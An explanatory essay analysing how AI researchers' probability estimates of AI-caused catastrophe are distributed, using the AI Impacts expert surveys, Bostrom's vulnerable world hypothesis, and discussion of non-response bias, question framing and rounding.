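# How Beliefs About Catastrophic Risk Are Distributed Among AI Researchers and Developers

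## What is being estimated, and why the low estimates matter

AI researchers and developers informally use "P(doom)" to mean a person's own probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Their estimates span almost the full range from 0 to 100%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites two computer scientists at the extremes. Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99%, while Yann LeCun, founder of the AI company AMI Labs, considers it effectively zero.

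Only a limited number of people and organisations have the skill and resources to help build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The number of them who think a catastrophe is unlikely affects whether anyone will build a dangerous system once it becomes possible, because someone who sees almost no danger has no safety reason to stop.

### Why an average does not answer the question

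Two hypothetical AI laboratories have ten researchers each, and every researcher estimates the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. In the uniform laboratory, all ten estimate 10%. In the split laboratory, eight estimate 0.5% and two estimate 48%.

| | Uniform laboratory | Split laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 10% | 0.5% |
| Lower quartile | 10% | 0.5% |
| Share below 1% | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

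The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, so a few high answers can raise it a lot. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, and the quartiles are the points a quarter and three quarters of the way through that order. A cumulative share is the proportion of people whose answer is below (or at) a chosen value, such as the eight in ten here who answered below 1%.

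If researchers would work on a risky system only when their own estimate was below 1%, nobody in the uniform laboratory would work on it, but eight people in the split one would, even though the two laboratories have the same average. The share of people with estimates below the threshold is therefore the useful number for judging who is willing to build. The median is a poor substitute, because it could be 5% whether nearly half the group answered zero or nobody answered below 4%.

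Real answers look lopsided too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked published researchers how likely human extinction or something comparably bad was. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 14% or 16%, depending on whether the question set a limit of a hundred years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) goes further and describes two populations of experts, one that views AI as a controllable tool and gives a low p(doom), and one that views it as an uncontrollable agent and gives a high one. If this is right, the split laboratory is the better model of the field, but confirming it would take the full distribution of answers, not just the mean and median.

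### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known general argument for why a small group at one end of a distribution can decide the outcome for everybody in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

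The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. This is much less severe than extinction, and he sketches a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

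The semi-anarchic default condition is his description of the present world order, and it has three parts:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. It lacks a dependable way to solve coordination problems between states, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
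- Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom names these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Hardly anyone wants to destroy a city, but if each person has some small chance of wanting to, whether from hatred, delusion, a scheme of extortion or curiosity, then a population of billions contains hundreds who would. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no threat of punishment could deter. He suggests that halving this residual would reduce this type of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe with a new technology.

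Frontier AI does not fit this picture well, at least while it remains hard and expensive to build. Malice is so rare that it turns up reliably only in a huge population, while optimism about one's own field is common. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten thousand people in the world had the skills. At a rate of one in a million, the expected number of apocalyptic actors among them would be 0.01, and at ten times that rate it would be 0.1. If a third of the same ten thousand thought a catastrophe very unlikely, that would be more than three thousand people.

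### Causing a catastrophe without wanting one

Bostrom's paper also covers disasters that nobody seeks, and his main example comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory at Los Alamos, ordered calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The first nuclear test in 1945 confirmed this. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction, and the other one contributed more. Bostrom then imagines a world, "Castle Bravissimo", in which ignition was physically possible and as easy to overlook as the second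 isotope's contribution, and human history ends in 1945.

He also considers a case in which the calculations had shown a 1% chance of ignition and removing the doubt would have taken ten more years of study. The project's leaders would presumably have preferred to wait, but they would also have feared that Germany might not wait, and might have gone ahead for that reason.

These two versions correspond to two ways a capable builder could bring about an AI catastrophe. A *low-estimate builder* puts the probability of catastrophe below some stated cut-off and sees little reason to hold back. No cut-off is natural, so it makes sense to look at 1%, 5% and 10%. A *risk-tolerant builder* gives a substantial probability and builds anyway, perhaps because the benefits look large enough, or because a less careful rival might otherwise get there first. As an example of risk tolerance, Growiec and Prettner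 observed in 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had mentioned figures of about 10–25% in interviews while their companies stayed "firmly on the path of unabated AI development".

Whether someone chooses to build depends on both their estimated probability of catastrophe and their decision threshold, the highest probability at which they would still build. Someone who believes the probability is 1% and would accept 2% goes ahead, and so does someone who believes it is 20% and would accept 25%. Someone who believes it is 3% and would accept only 0.1% does not. Counting the people with low estimates therefore doesn't give the number willing to build, because it leaves out people with high estimates who would accept the risk and includes some people with low estimates who would refuse. Most surveys measure only the probability. The threshold is much harder to observe, and researchers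 often have to infer it from what people do.

In Bostrom's typology, the risk-tolerant builder belongs under "Type-2a" vulnerabilities, where powerful actors have incentives to take a devastating action or to risk one. He gives a race to build superintelligence as a possible real example: a leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and giving up the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. The low-estimate builder is closest to his "Type-0", which can arise without ill-intentioned actors, when ordinarily responsible people examine a technology and wrongly judge that its benefits outweigh its harms.

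The fit with Type-0 is imperfect, though. Bostrom stipulates that in a Type-0 case the key actors would go ahead even if they were adequately coordinated. AI developers disagree with one another, and a coordinated group of them might well decide to wait even if its most optimistic member would go ahead alone. Bostrom calls this problem the "unilateralist's curse". The spread of beliefs therefore matters as well as the typical belief.

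*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists reasons why a developer might voluntarily deploy an AI system too powerful for humanity to stop or survive. One is indifference, where extinction is a side effect of a goal the developer cares about more. Another is confusion, where morally muddled arguments persuade a developer who would normally never threaten human welfare. The paper calls such developers "misguided persons" and proposes measures to prevent them from obtaining powerful AI. That description doesn't fit either kind of builder very well. A low-estimate builder may be careful, well-meaning and clear about ethics, and differ from worried colleagues only in how they interpret the evidence.

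People with low estimates may also be right, and the argument so far does not assume otherwise. The physicists who concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere had a low estimate, acted on it, and were correct. Those who predicted the yield of Castle Bravo also calculated a range, but the actual yield was nearly twice the top of it. Before the tests, an outsider would have found it hard to tell the sound calculation from the flawed one. For this argument, the number of AI builders with low estimates matters only if the technology is dangerous, because they are then the people least likely to stop voluntarily.

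### What people mean by doom

An estimate can look low only because the person giving it has a narrow outcome in mind. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. People who give these numbers also don't always put much weight on them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, recently gave 10–20%, but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

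*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the possible endpoints more exactly. Extinction means no living humans remain. Irreversible collapse means humanity has permanently lost the ability to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, although people may still be alive. Permanent disempowerment means humans have lost any meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it, possibly while living in comfort. The three can overlap but are not equivalent, so averaging one person's probability of extinction with another's probability of disempowerment would be a mistake.

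Time frames and conditions cause as much trouble. King points out in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that the term can refer to the probability of death within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after superintelligence arrives, if it does. That last condition can move a person across a cut-off. A builder who thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 16% chance of catastrophe if it comes (and none otherwise), has a conditional estimate of 16% and an overall estimate of 8%. Only the overall estimate puts them below the 10% cut-off for low-estimate builders. Surveys contain both kinds of question. In one question, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Their other questions asked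 only about "future AI advances".

A commenter on King's essay invented a case that shows how badly a quoted p(doom) can mislead. Bob says that his p(doom) is about 5% and that building AI is worth the risk. He uses "doom" to mean AI killing everyone. He also thinks it 95% likely that humans will end up disempowered, and he accepts this as a consequence of building AI. Alice counts disempowerment as doom, so she takes him for an optimist. Anyone who used quoted p(doom) figures to count the builders who see little risk would make the same mistake and include Bob.

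The phrase *extinction-level outcome* avoids part of this problem. It follows the wording Grace and colleagues used when they asked researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Under that wording, Bob's answer should be at least 95% if the disempowerment he expects is permanent and severe. The phrase still combines two outcomes that some people judge very differently, and respondents must decide what counts as severe. But it is the closest thing the field has to a common measure, and p(doom) figures from interviews are only loosely comparable with it.

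### Whose beliefs the evidence covers

No one has surveyed capable builders as such. The available evidence concerns three populations that overlap with them to different degrees.

Published researchers are people who have recently had papers accepted at the main AI conferences and journals. Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 of them in the fall of 2023. Many published researchers work in universities or on narrow technical problems and have never helped train a frontier system, but companies hire from this group.

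The staff of frontier companies build frontier AI systems. An engineer with a low estimate cannot build one alone, because it takes a large team and a great deal of computing power. Whether a system gets built depends on whether a company can find and keep enough people willing to do the work, and it needs only a small part of the field.

Company leaders decide what to train and when to release it, so their beliefs affect the outcome most directly. There are few of them, and most evidence of their views comes from interviews and public statements, which investors, regulators and prospective employees also hear. Researchers generally have better data on the estimates of people further from the decision to build.

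## What surveys of published researchers show about the full range of estimates

The most detailed data on how widely AI researchers disagree comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it with academic collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The latest published answers date from October 2023, and the field has changed a great deal since. The survey also ran in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads it, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but they do not appear to have come out.

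### The four questions about catastrophe

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues identified about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They reached 18,459 working email addresses and offered $50 for taking part. Of the people they reached, 2,778 (15%) responded, and the other 85% could hold different views. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it.

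Nearly everyone answered two questions about catastrophe. The first asked how positive or negative the overall impact on humanity would be "in the long run", assuming high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes: "extremely good", "on balance good", roughly neutral, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad". The survey's example of the best outcome was rapid growth in human flourishing, and its example of the worst was human extinction.

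The second question was more direct, and each respondent saw one of three versions, chosen at random. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording. All three versions began "What probability do you put on" and described an extinction-level outcome in the words already quoted. The cause was "future AI advances" in the general version and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the loss-of-control version. The century version added "within the next 100 years" to the general one.

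| Question | Answers | Mean | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI's long-run impact: "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | not reported |
| Direct, general version | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 19 points |
| Direct, loss-of-control version | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 29 points |
| Direct, century version | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 19.9 points |

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers. A range of 19 percentage points with a median of only 5% shows very wide disagreement.

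Respondents in 2023 gave higher probabilities to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI advances in general, which is inconsistent because the first is only one way the second could happen. The same thing had happened a year earlier. Grace, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), suggested that the difference might only reflect different people answering each version of the question, with the median close to the divide between 5% and 10%. That explanation was reasonable for groups of 149 and 162 people. It is less convincing for 2023, when the groups were four to nine times as large and the two means differed by about 2.7 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce, so the wording itself probably affects some answers.

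The HLMI question has the lowest mean of the four, even though it assumes that very powerful AI will exist, which ought to push estimates up. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, and they may have given "on balance bad" some of the probability they would otherwise have given to disaster.

### How many respondents fall below each cut-off

On the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), Grace and colleagues found that 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. About 38% gave at least 10%, and one in ten gave at least 25%. On the direct questions, the share giving at least 10% was 47% for the general version, 51% for the version about loss of control and 41% for the version limited to the next 100 years.

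| Estimate | HLMI question | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | not reported; probably between a quarter and two fifths | not reported; probably about a quarter at 1% or less |
| Below 5% | 42% | at most about 45% |
| Below 10% | 62% | 49% to 59% |
| Below 25% | about 90% | not reported |

The paper's text describes the direct-question shares as people who answered "greater than 10%", while its chart labels them "10% or higher". The chart must be right, because the median for the loss-of-control version was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if more than half of the respondents had answered above 10%. The 45% figure comes from a remark in AI Impacts' FAQ that the 45th percentile of the combined direct answers is still 5%, so no more than about 45% of people answered below 5%.

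In 2023, a little over two fifths of published researchers gave estimates below 5%, and half to three fifths gave estimates below 10%. Neither share depends much on which question is used.

The 1% cut-off is the most relevant to whether somebody would build without hesitation, but it is the worst documented. Neither the preprint nor the journal version reports how many people answered exactly 0, or below 1%, in 2023. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could count them. Until someone publishes a count, the reported figures allow a rough estimate.

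For the direct questions, the interquartile ranges suggest what the quartiles were, because people tend to answer this sort of question in round numbers. A range of 19 points around a median of 5% fits quartiles of 1% and 20% well, whereas a pair such as 2% and 21% would include a number that isn't round. Similarly, 29 points suggests 1% and 30%, and 19.9 points suggests 0.1% and 20%. If these guesses are right, at least a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less on every version, and at least a quarter gave 0.1% or less when the question covered only the next hundred years.

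On the HLMI question, at most 36% of respondents in 2023 can have ruled out an extremely bad outcome, since Grace and colleagues report that 64% gave a non-zero probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. In the previous round, 25% gave an extremely bad outcome zero probability, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). If that share stayed about the same, at least about a quarter of respondents in 2023 gave a probability below 1%. No more than 42% can have done so, because that is the share who answered below 5%.

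Someone who answered 0% could consider catastrophe impossible, or could have rounded down from a very small probability. Grace writes in the FAQ that she wouldn't be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers stood for tiny fractions of a percent. The 0% answers are below the cut-off either way, but some of the 1% answers may belong below it too, which would make the true share of very low estimates somewhat larger.

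### Why the mean is so far above the median

High answers can move the mean far more than low ones. If the median is 5%, a respondent who thinks catastrophe is impossible is only 5 points below it, while one who thinks it nearly certain can be more than 90 points above it.

This effect is strong in the answers to the general version of the direct question, if the quartiles were indeed 1% and 20%. The lowest quarter of respondents then adds at most 0.25 points to the mean, the next quarter at most 1.25, and the third at most 5, for a total of at most 6.5 points. The mean was 16.2%, so the top quarter must add at least 9.7 points, more than the other three quarters combined, and their average answer must have been at least about 39%.

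The 2022 answers to the HLMI question show the same pattern. In AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), Grace put all the responses in order and found that 9% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 50%, up from 3% in 2016. Those respondents account for at least 4.5 percentage points of the 14% mean.

These figures also only partly fit Growiec and Prettner's suggestion that experts form two populations, one with low estimates and one with high estimates. On the 2023 HLMI question, about 48% of respondents gave at least 5% and less than 25%, a range where few people should fall if the field consisted of one camp near zero and another that expects disaster. There does seem to be a cluster at the bottom, since many people answered 0 or close to it. Above that, the published shares seem to decline gradually rather than form a second cluster.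 The split laboratory with eight people at 0.5% and two at 48% roughly matches the lower end of the distribution but leaves out the large middle.

### Optimists who expect some chance of disaster

In the 2023 survey, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones. Of that group, 48.4% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

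A respondent can count as a net optimist and still see some chance of an extremely bad outcome, because the comparison adds up probabilities and ignores how good or bad each outcome would be. Take someone who gives 20% to extremely good, 35% to good, 20% to neutral, 15% to bad and 10% to extremely bad. Good outcomes total 55% and bad ones 25%, so this person counts as an optimist despite giving a 10% chance to something like extinction. The average answers are similar. AI Impacts reports means of 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9% for the five outcomes, or 52% good and 27% bad in total. Likewise, 58.6% of the net pessimists gave at least 5% to extremely good outcomes.

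Multiplying the shares out gives the make-up of the whole sample:

| | Below 5% for "extremely bad" | 5% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes more likely than bad | 35% | 33% |
| Good outcomes not more likely | 7% | 25% |

A third of all respondents thought AI was more likely to turn out well than badly but also saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Someone with those beliefs could easily choose to build AI despite the risk. Whether they would depends on how much risk they would accept, which the survey didn't measure.

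In the closest question to this, AI Impacts asked 675 of the respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose somewhat or much slower progress, 27% the current speed, and 38% somewhat or much faster. So 65% did not want a slowdown, while 58% of the full sample gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. If the 675 were typical, at least 23% of researchers must see a serious chance of catastrophe and yet not think that slowing down is the best response. Preferring a certain pace is still very different from agreeing to build a dangerous system oneself.

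Researchers who give low estimates may still care about safety. In the same survey, 70% of those who answered thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it does, and 8% thought it should give less. By the same arithmetic, at least 12% of researchers gave estimates below 5% and still wanted safety research to have more priority.

### What earlier surveys found

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of the first surveys of this kind in 2012 and 2013, among conference participants, members of a Greek AI association and highly cited authors. Respondents put the chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. In the AI Impacts surveys, the average probabilities for the corresponding outcomes add up to 23% in 2016, 31% in 2022 and 27% in 2023. The samples are too different for a strict comparison, but substantial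 worry among AI experts predates ChatGPT by a decade.

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues sent a survey to 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 took part. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 2% chance and extremely good ones a 20% chance. The four surveys of published researchers that used roughly the same outcome categories compare as follows.

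| Year of survey | Median for "extremely bad" | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | 9% | not reported |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 2% | not reported | not reported |
| 2022 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2023 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The 2019 survey stands out for its much larger share of low estimates. Its median of 2% means that at least half of respondents gave 2% or less, whereas in 2023 only 42% gave less than 5%. This difference is not good evidence that concern dipped and later recovered, because AI Impacts notes that Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, and warns that much of their data is not directly comparable with the 2016 and 2022 rounds. On the evidence available, the 2019 result is best treated as a separate estimate of opinion in the same field, made with different questions, and it suggests that the share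 below 5% could be more than half.

The median in the AI Impacts series has not moved since 2016, but the upper tail grew between 2016 and 2022, as the share of respondents giving an estimate of 50% or more rose from 3% to 9%. By 2023 the mean had fallen back to its 2016 level. The addition of four new venues to the sample in 2023 is unlikely to explain the fall, since Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences had very similar opinions to everyone else.

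It is doubtful that researchers became less worried that year, because answers to the direct questions barely changed. The mean went from 15.7% to 16.2% for the general version and from 20.5% to 19.4% for the loss-of-control version, while the medians and interquartile ranges stayed the same. The groups that answered these questions in 2022 were small, so a modest shift could have gone unnoticed. But a fall in concern large enough to lower the HLMI mean from 14% to 9% should also have shown up in these answers.

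Researchers' expectations about timing, by contrast, changed a lot between 2022 and 2023. The combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey, then jumped to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Respondents expected human-level AI thirteen years sooner, but their typical estimate of how dangerous it would be did not change. This is some reason to think the 2023 risk figures are less outdated than their age suggests, although one year of stability, just after ChatGPT appeared, is weak evidence about the three years that followed.

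In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of the 327 participants agreed and 64% disagreed. The question didn't define "plausible" as a probability, so the answers can't be matched to any of the cut-offs, and the survey reached only about 5% of its target population. But the answers also confirm that rejecting the idea altogether is common among people who publish in the field.

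### Which researchers give low estimates

Low estimates turn up in every group that the survey separates, and the differences between groups are mostly small.

Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect. The citation figures support this. Overall, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, compared with 59.0% of those with more than 1,000 citations and 56.3% of those with more than 10,000. But the share falls with years of experience, from 54.4% among people with at least five years in their current field to 51.4% with at least ten and 48.0% with at least twenty. The paper does not give the size of these groups, so the pattern could be partly noise, but it is steady enough to take seriously.

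On the direct questions, people who had studied for their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, while those who had studied in North America or Europe gave 5%. On the HLMI question, the Asian and North American medians were both 5%.

Two tables in the appendix contradict each other about respondents who had thought more about the subject. In one, 71% of the 1,113 respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought about them little. The other table gives both groups a median of 5% on the same question. The tables cannot both be right, because if 71% of a group answered above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%.

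The first table is probably the wrong one. Its percentages imply that about 1,000 people gave estimates above 10%, but only about 1,020 respondents in the entire survey gave 10% or more. That would leave about 20 of the other 970 respondents, most of whom had given the subject a moderate amount of thought, and 2% is too low to be believable for that group. The direct questions suggest a much weaker relationship between thought and estimates, with a median of 9% for people who had thought more and 5% for people who had thought less. Even that difference may not mean that reflection raises estimates, since people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject.

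The most useful comparison for understanding AI developers is between researchers in industry and those in academia. Both groups had the same median estimate of the danger, 5%, on the HLMI question and the direct ones. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about the benefits, with a median of 12.75% for extremely good outcomes, compared with 10% in academia, and 30% for outcomes that were good on balance, compared with 25%.

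The two groups could have equal medians even if one had more people near zero, and the paper reports no cumulative shares for either group. "Industry" also covers every company that publishes research, and only a small part of that is frontier development. Industry researchers were also less likely to reply. In the samples Grace and colleagues looked up, they were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

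## How far wording and non-response could change the share of low estimates

On the survey question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 42% of the researchers who replied gave extremely bad outcomes a probability below 5%. AI Impacts received no reply from 85% of the people it contacted.

If every researcher who didn't respond would have answered 5% or more, about 6% of everyone contacted would have estimates below 5% (42.2% of the 15% who responded). If all of them would have answered below 5%, the share would be about 91% (that 6% plus the 85% who didn't respond). The same calculation gives a range of 9% to 94% for estimates below 10%. Neither extreme is believable, but narrowing the range requires assumptions or outside evidence about the non-respondents.

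A milder assumption is that people with low estimates replied at a somewhat different rate from everyone else. If a share *o* of respondents gave low estimates, and everyone else was *k* times as likely to reply, the true share is *ko* / (*ko* + 1 − *o*).

| Reply rate of people with low estimates, relative to others | True share below 5% | True share below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 69% | 83% |
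| Two thirds | 52% | 71% |
| Equal | 42% | 62% |
| One and a half times | 33% | 52% |
| Three times | 20% | 35% |

In a discussion below Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called a threefold difference in response rates implausibly large and said that even a twofold one would surprise him. The invitation described a survey about progress in AI, and a person's view of the risk is only loosely connected with whether they answer such an email. The same is true of many other traits, and they can't all have large effects. Christiano expected a difference of about one and a half times, similar to the largest gaps between demographic groups. That would put the true share of estimates below 5% between a third and a half.

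Another commenter was not persuaded. They pointed out that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%, and suggested offering more money to a smaller random sample. Grace answered that she had offered $100 the year before and that, if anything, fewer people had replied. The critic is right that a 15% response rate cannot rule out a serious bias, but it also doesn't show that one exists or which way it would run.

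### What the checks for bias can rule out

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women replied at 66% of the base rate, people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, and people in Asia at 84%. They write in the abstract of the journal version that "most groups responded at similar rates", which understates these differences.

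These gaps are consistent with a guess by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that junior people, who get less email, would be more likely to respond. Mitchell had ignored her own invitation, as she generally does when strangers email to ask her to do more work.

The absence of senior researchers affects the share of low estimates only if their views differ from those of respondents, and respondents' answers barely varied with citation count. Even if everyone in the field had at least twenty years' experience, the share of estimates below 5% would be only ten percentage points higher, assuming the veterans who replied are typical. Correcting for region would lower the share, because respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher answers to the direct questions about extinction.

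Demographic checks cannot detect sceptics who ignored the survey because they were sceptics, but AI Impacts has some other evidence about them. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most people had to open the survey to find out what it asked. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned human extinction. The share of estimates below 5% among everyone who opened the survey would be about 51% if all of these people had estimates that low, and about 36% if none did.

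Some researchers refuse to take part because of their opinions. In 2024 Grace asked non-respondents why they had not taken part in the survey, and two of the twelve who explained said they feared the consequences of such research. One worry was that it would help campaigns to slow AI down, and another was that long-term risks would draw attention away from "systemic problems". Grace took this to suggest that perhaps 10% of non-respondents have such motives, though she thinks the real figure is lower. If 10% of the 2023 non-respondents had refused for these reasons, all of them had estimates below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true share of estimates below 5% would be 47%.

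At the other end, people who work on AI safety were probably more willing than average to take part. Nearly all of them would presumably say they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, but only 10.3% of respondents gave that answer. Removing all of these respondents, and assuming that none had an estimate below 5%, again puts the share of low estimates at 47%. Making both corrections puts it at about 52%.

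All these calculations use assumptions that raise the share of low estimates, yet they still put close to half of researchers at 5% or above. They also assume that the large group who never opened the survey have roughly ordinary views, which nobody has tested. A small follow-up survey that pursued non-respondents until most answered would reduce the uncertainty more than any further analysis of the existing replies.

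### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that required respondents to assume HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts.

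A question that assumes HLMI will exist can hide low estimates, because someone who doubts that it ever will may still give a high answer. However, the assumption does not seem to have inflated the results, since a larger share of respondents gave 10% or more on the direct questions, which made no such assumption.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, the AI's capabilities or when it would have them. This is a good reason to doubt that everyone who answered 5% had the same event in mind. AI Impacts concedes that some respondents wrote comments about risks other than extinction, and that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probabilities given. If so, more than 42% of respondents would have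 put the probability of extinction alone below 5%.

Grace replied to the critics that researchers' views on existential risk deserve at least one survey, alongside work on other concerns. She has also defended asking for guesses that aren't based on a good model. People had often assumed that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and even rough answers can disprove this. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction from AI, which counts against the charge that the survey pressed one theme on people.

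Dietterich doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis, and Grace herself recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates. This weakens the survey more as evidence about how dangerous AI is than as evidence about who might build it, because people act on casual beliefs as well as careful ones.

### How percentages and odds change the answers

A framing effect occurs when the wording of a question, or the examples that come with it, changes the answers. The 2023 survey found large framing effects. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of being feasible, the combined forecast was 17 years away. When they named the years and asked for probabilities, the combined forecast reached 50% only after 34 years. Respondents also expected machines to become able to do every occupation about 70 years after they could do every task, although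 an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks.

Changing how the question was asked had a much larger effect in research connected with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute also surveyed the public. When it asked college graduates for a percentage, their median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 2%. A follow-up survey first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

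If AI researchers reacted the same way, nearly all of them would give estimates below the 1% cut-off, including those who had answered 50%. The survey would then be almost useless for measuring how many people see a serious danger.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt this. It knows of only one observation of the effect. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number should choose 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Many respondents also gave answers well above 10%, which are difficult to explain as attempts to express tiny probabilities. And people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines, and had presumably come across other examples of rare disasters, gave somewhat higher estimates than others did.

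The argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because a respondent may have no number in mind, only a feeling that catastrophe is very unlikely but possible, and then search for a percentage that sounds right. Most percentages people meet in daily life lie between 1 and 99, so 5% sounds low, but the same probability written as "1 in 20" sounds alarmingly high in a list that includes lightning strikes. The comparison with people who had thought more about the risk is also weak evidence, because being worried about it leads people to think about it more.

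The experiment also doesn't show that the lower figure is the true belief. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples at once, and 1 in 30 million may be as much a product of the question as 2% was. Repeating the experiment with AI researchers, with one group seeing the odds format without examples, would show how much their low estimates depend on wording. Until then, the order of the answers is more trustworthy than their size. A researcher who answered 1% probably sees less danger than one who answered 30%.

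### Rounding and the cut-offs

People asked for a probability tend to choose 0, 1, 5, 10 or another round number. This rounding can distort low estimates proportionally much more than high ones. Someone who thinks 32% and writes 30% has changed the figure by a sixteenth, while someone who thinks 0.01% and writes 1% has multiplied it by a hundred.

The usual cut-offs also coincide with the most popular answers, so the share of low estimates depends heavily on whether it includes people who answered exactly at the cut-off. On the HLMI question, 42% of respondents answered below 5% and 62% answered below 10%. Most of the 20% in between probably wrote exactly 5%, so counting answers "at 5% or below" instead of "below 5%" could raise the share from 42% to almost 62%.

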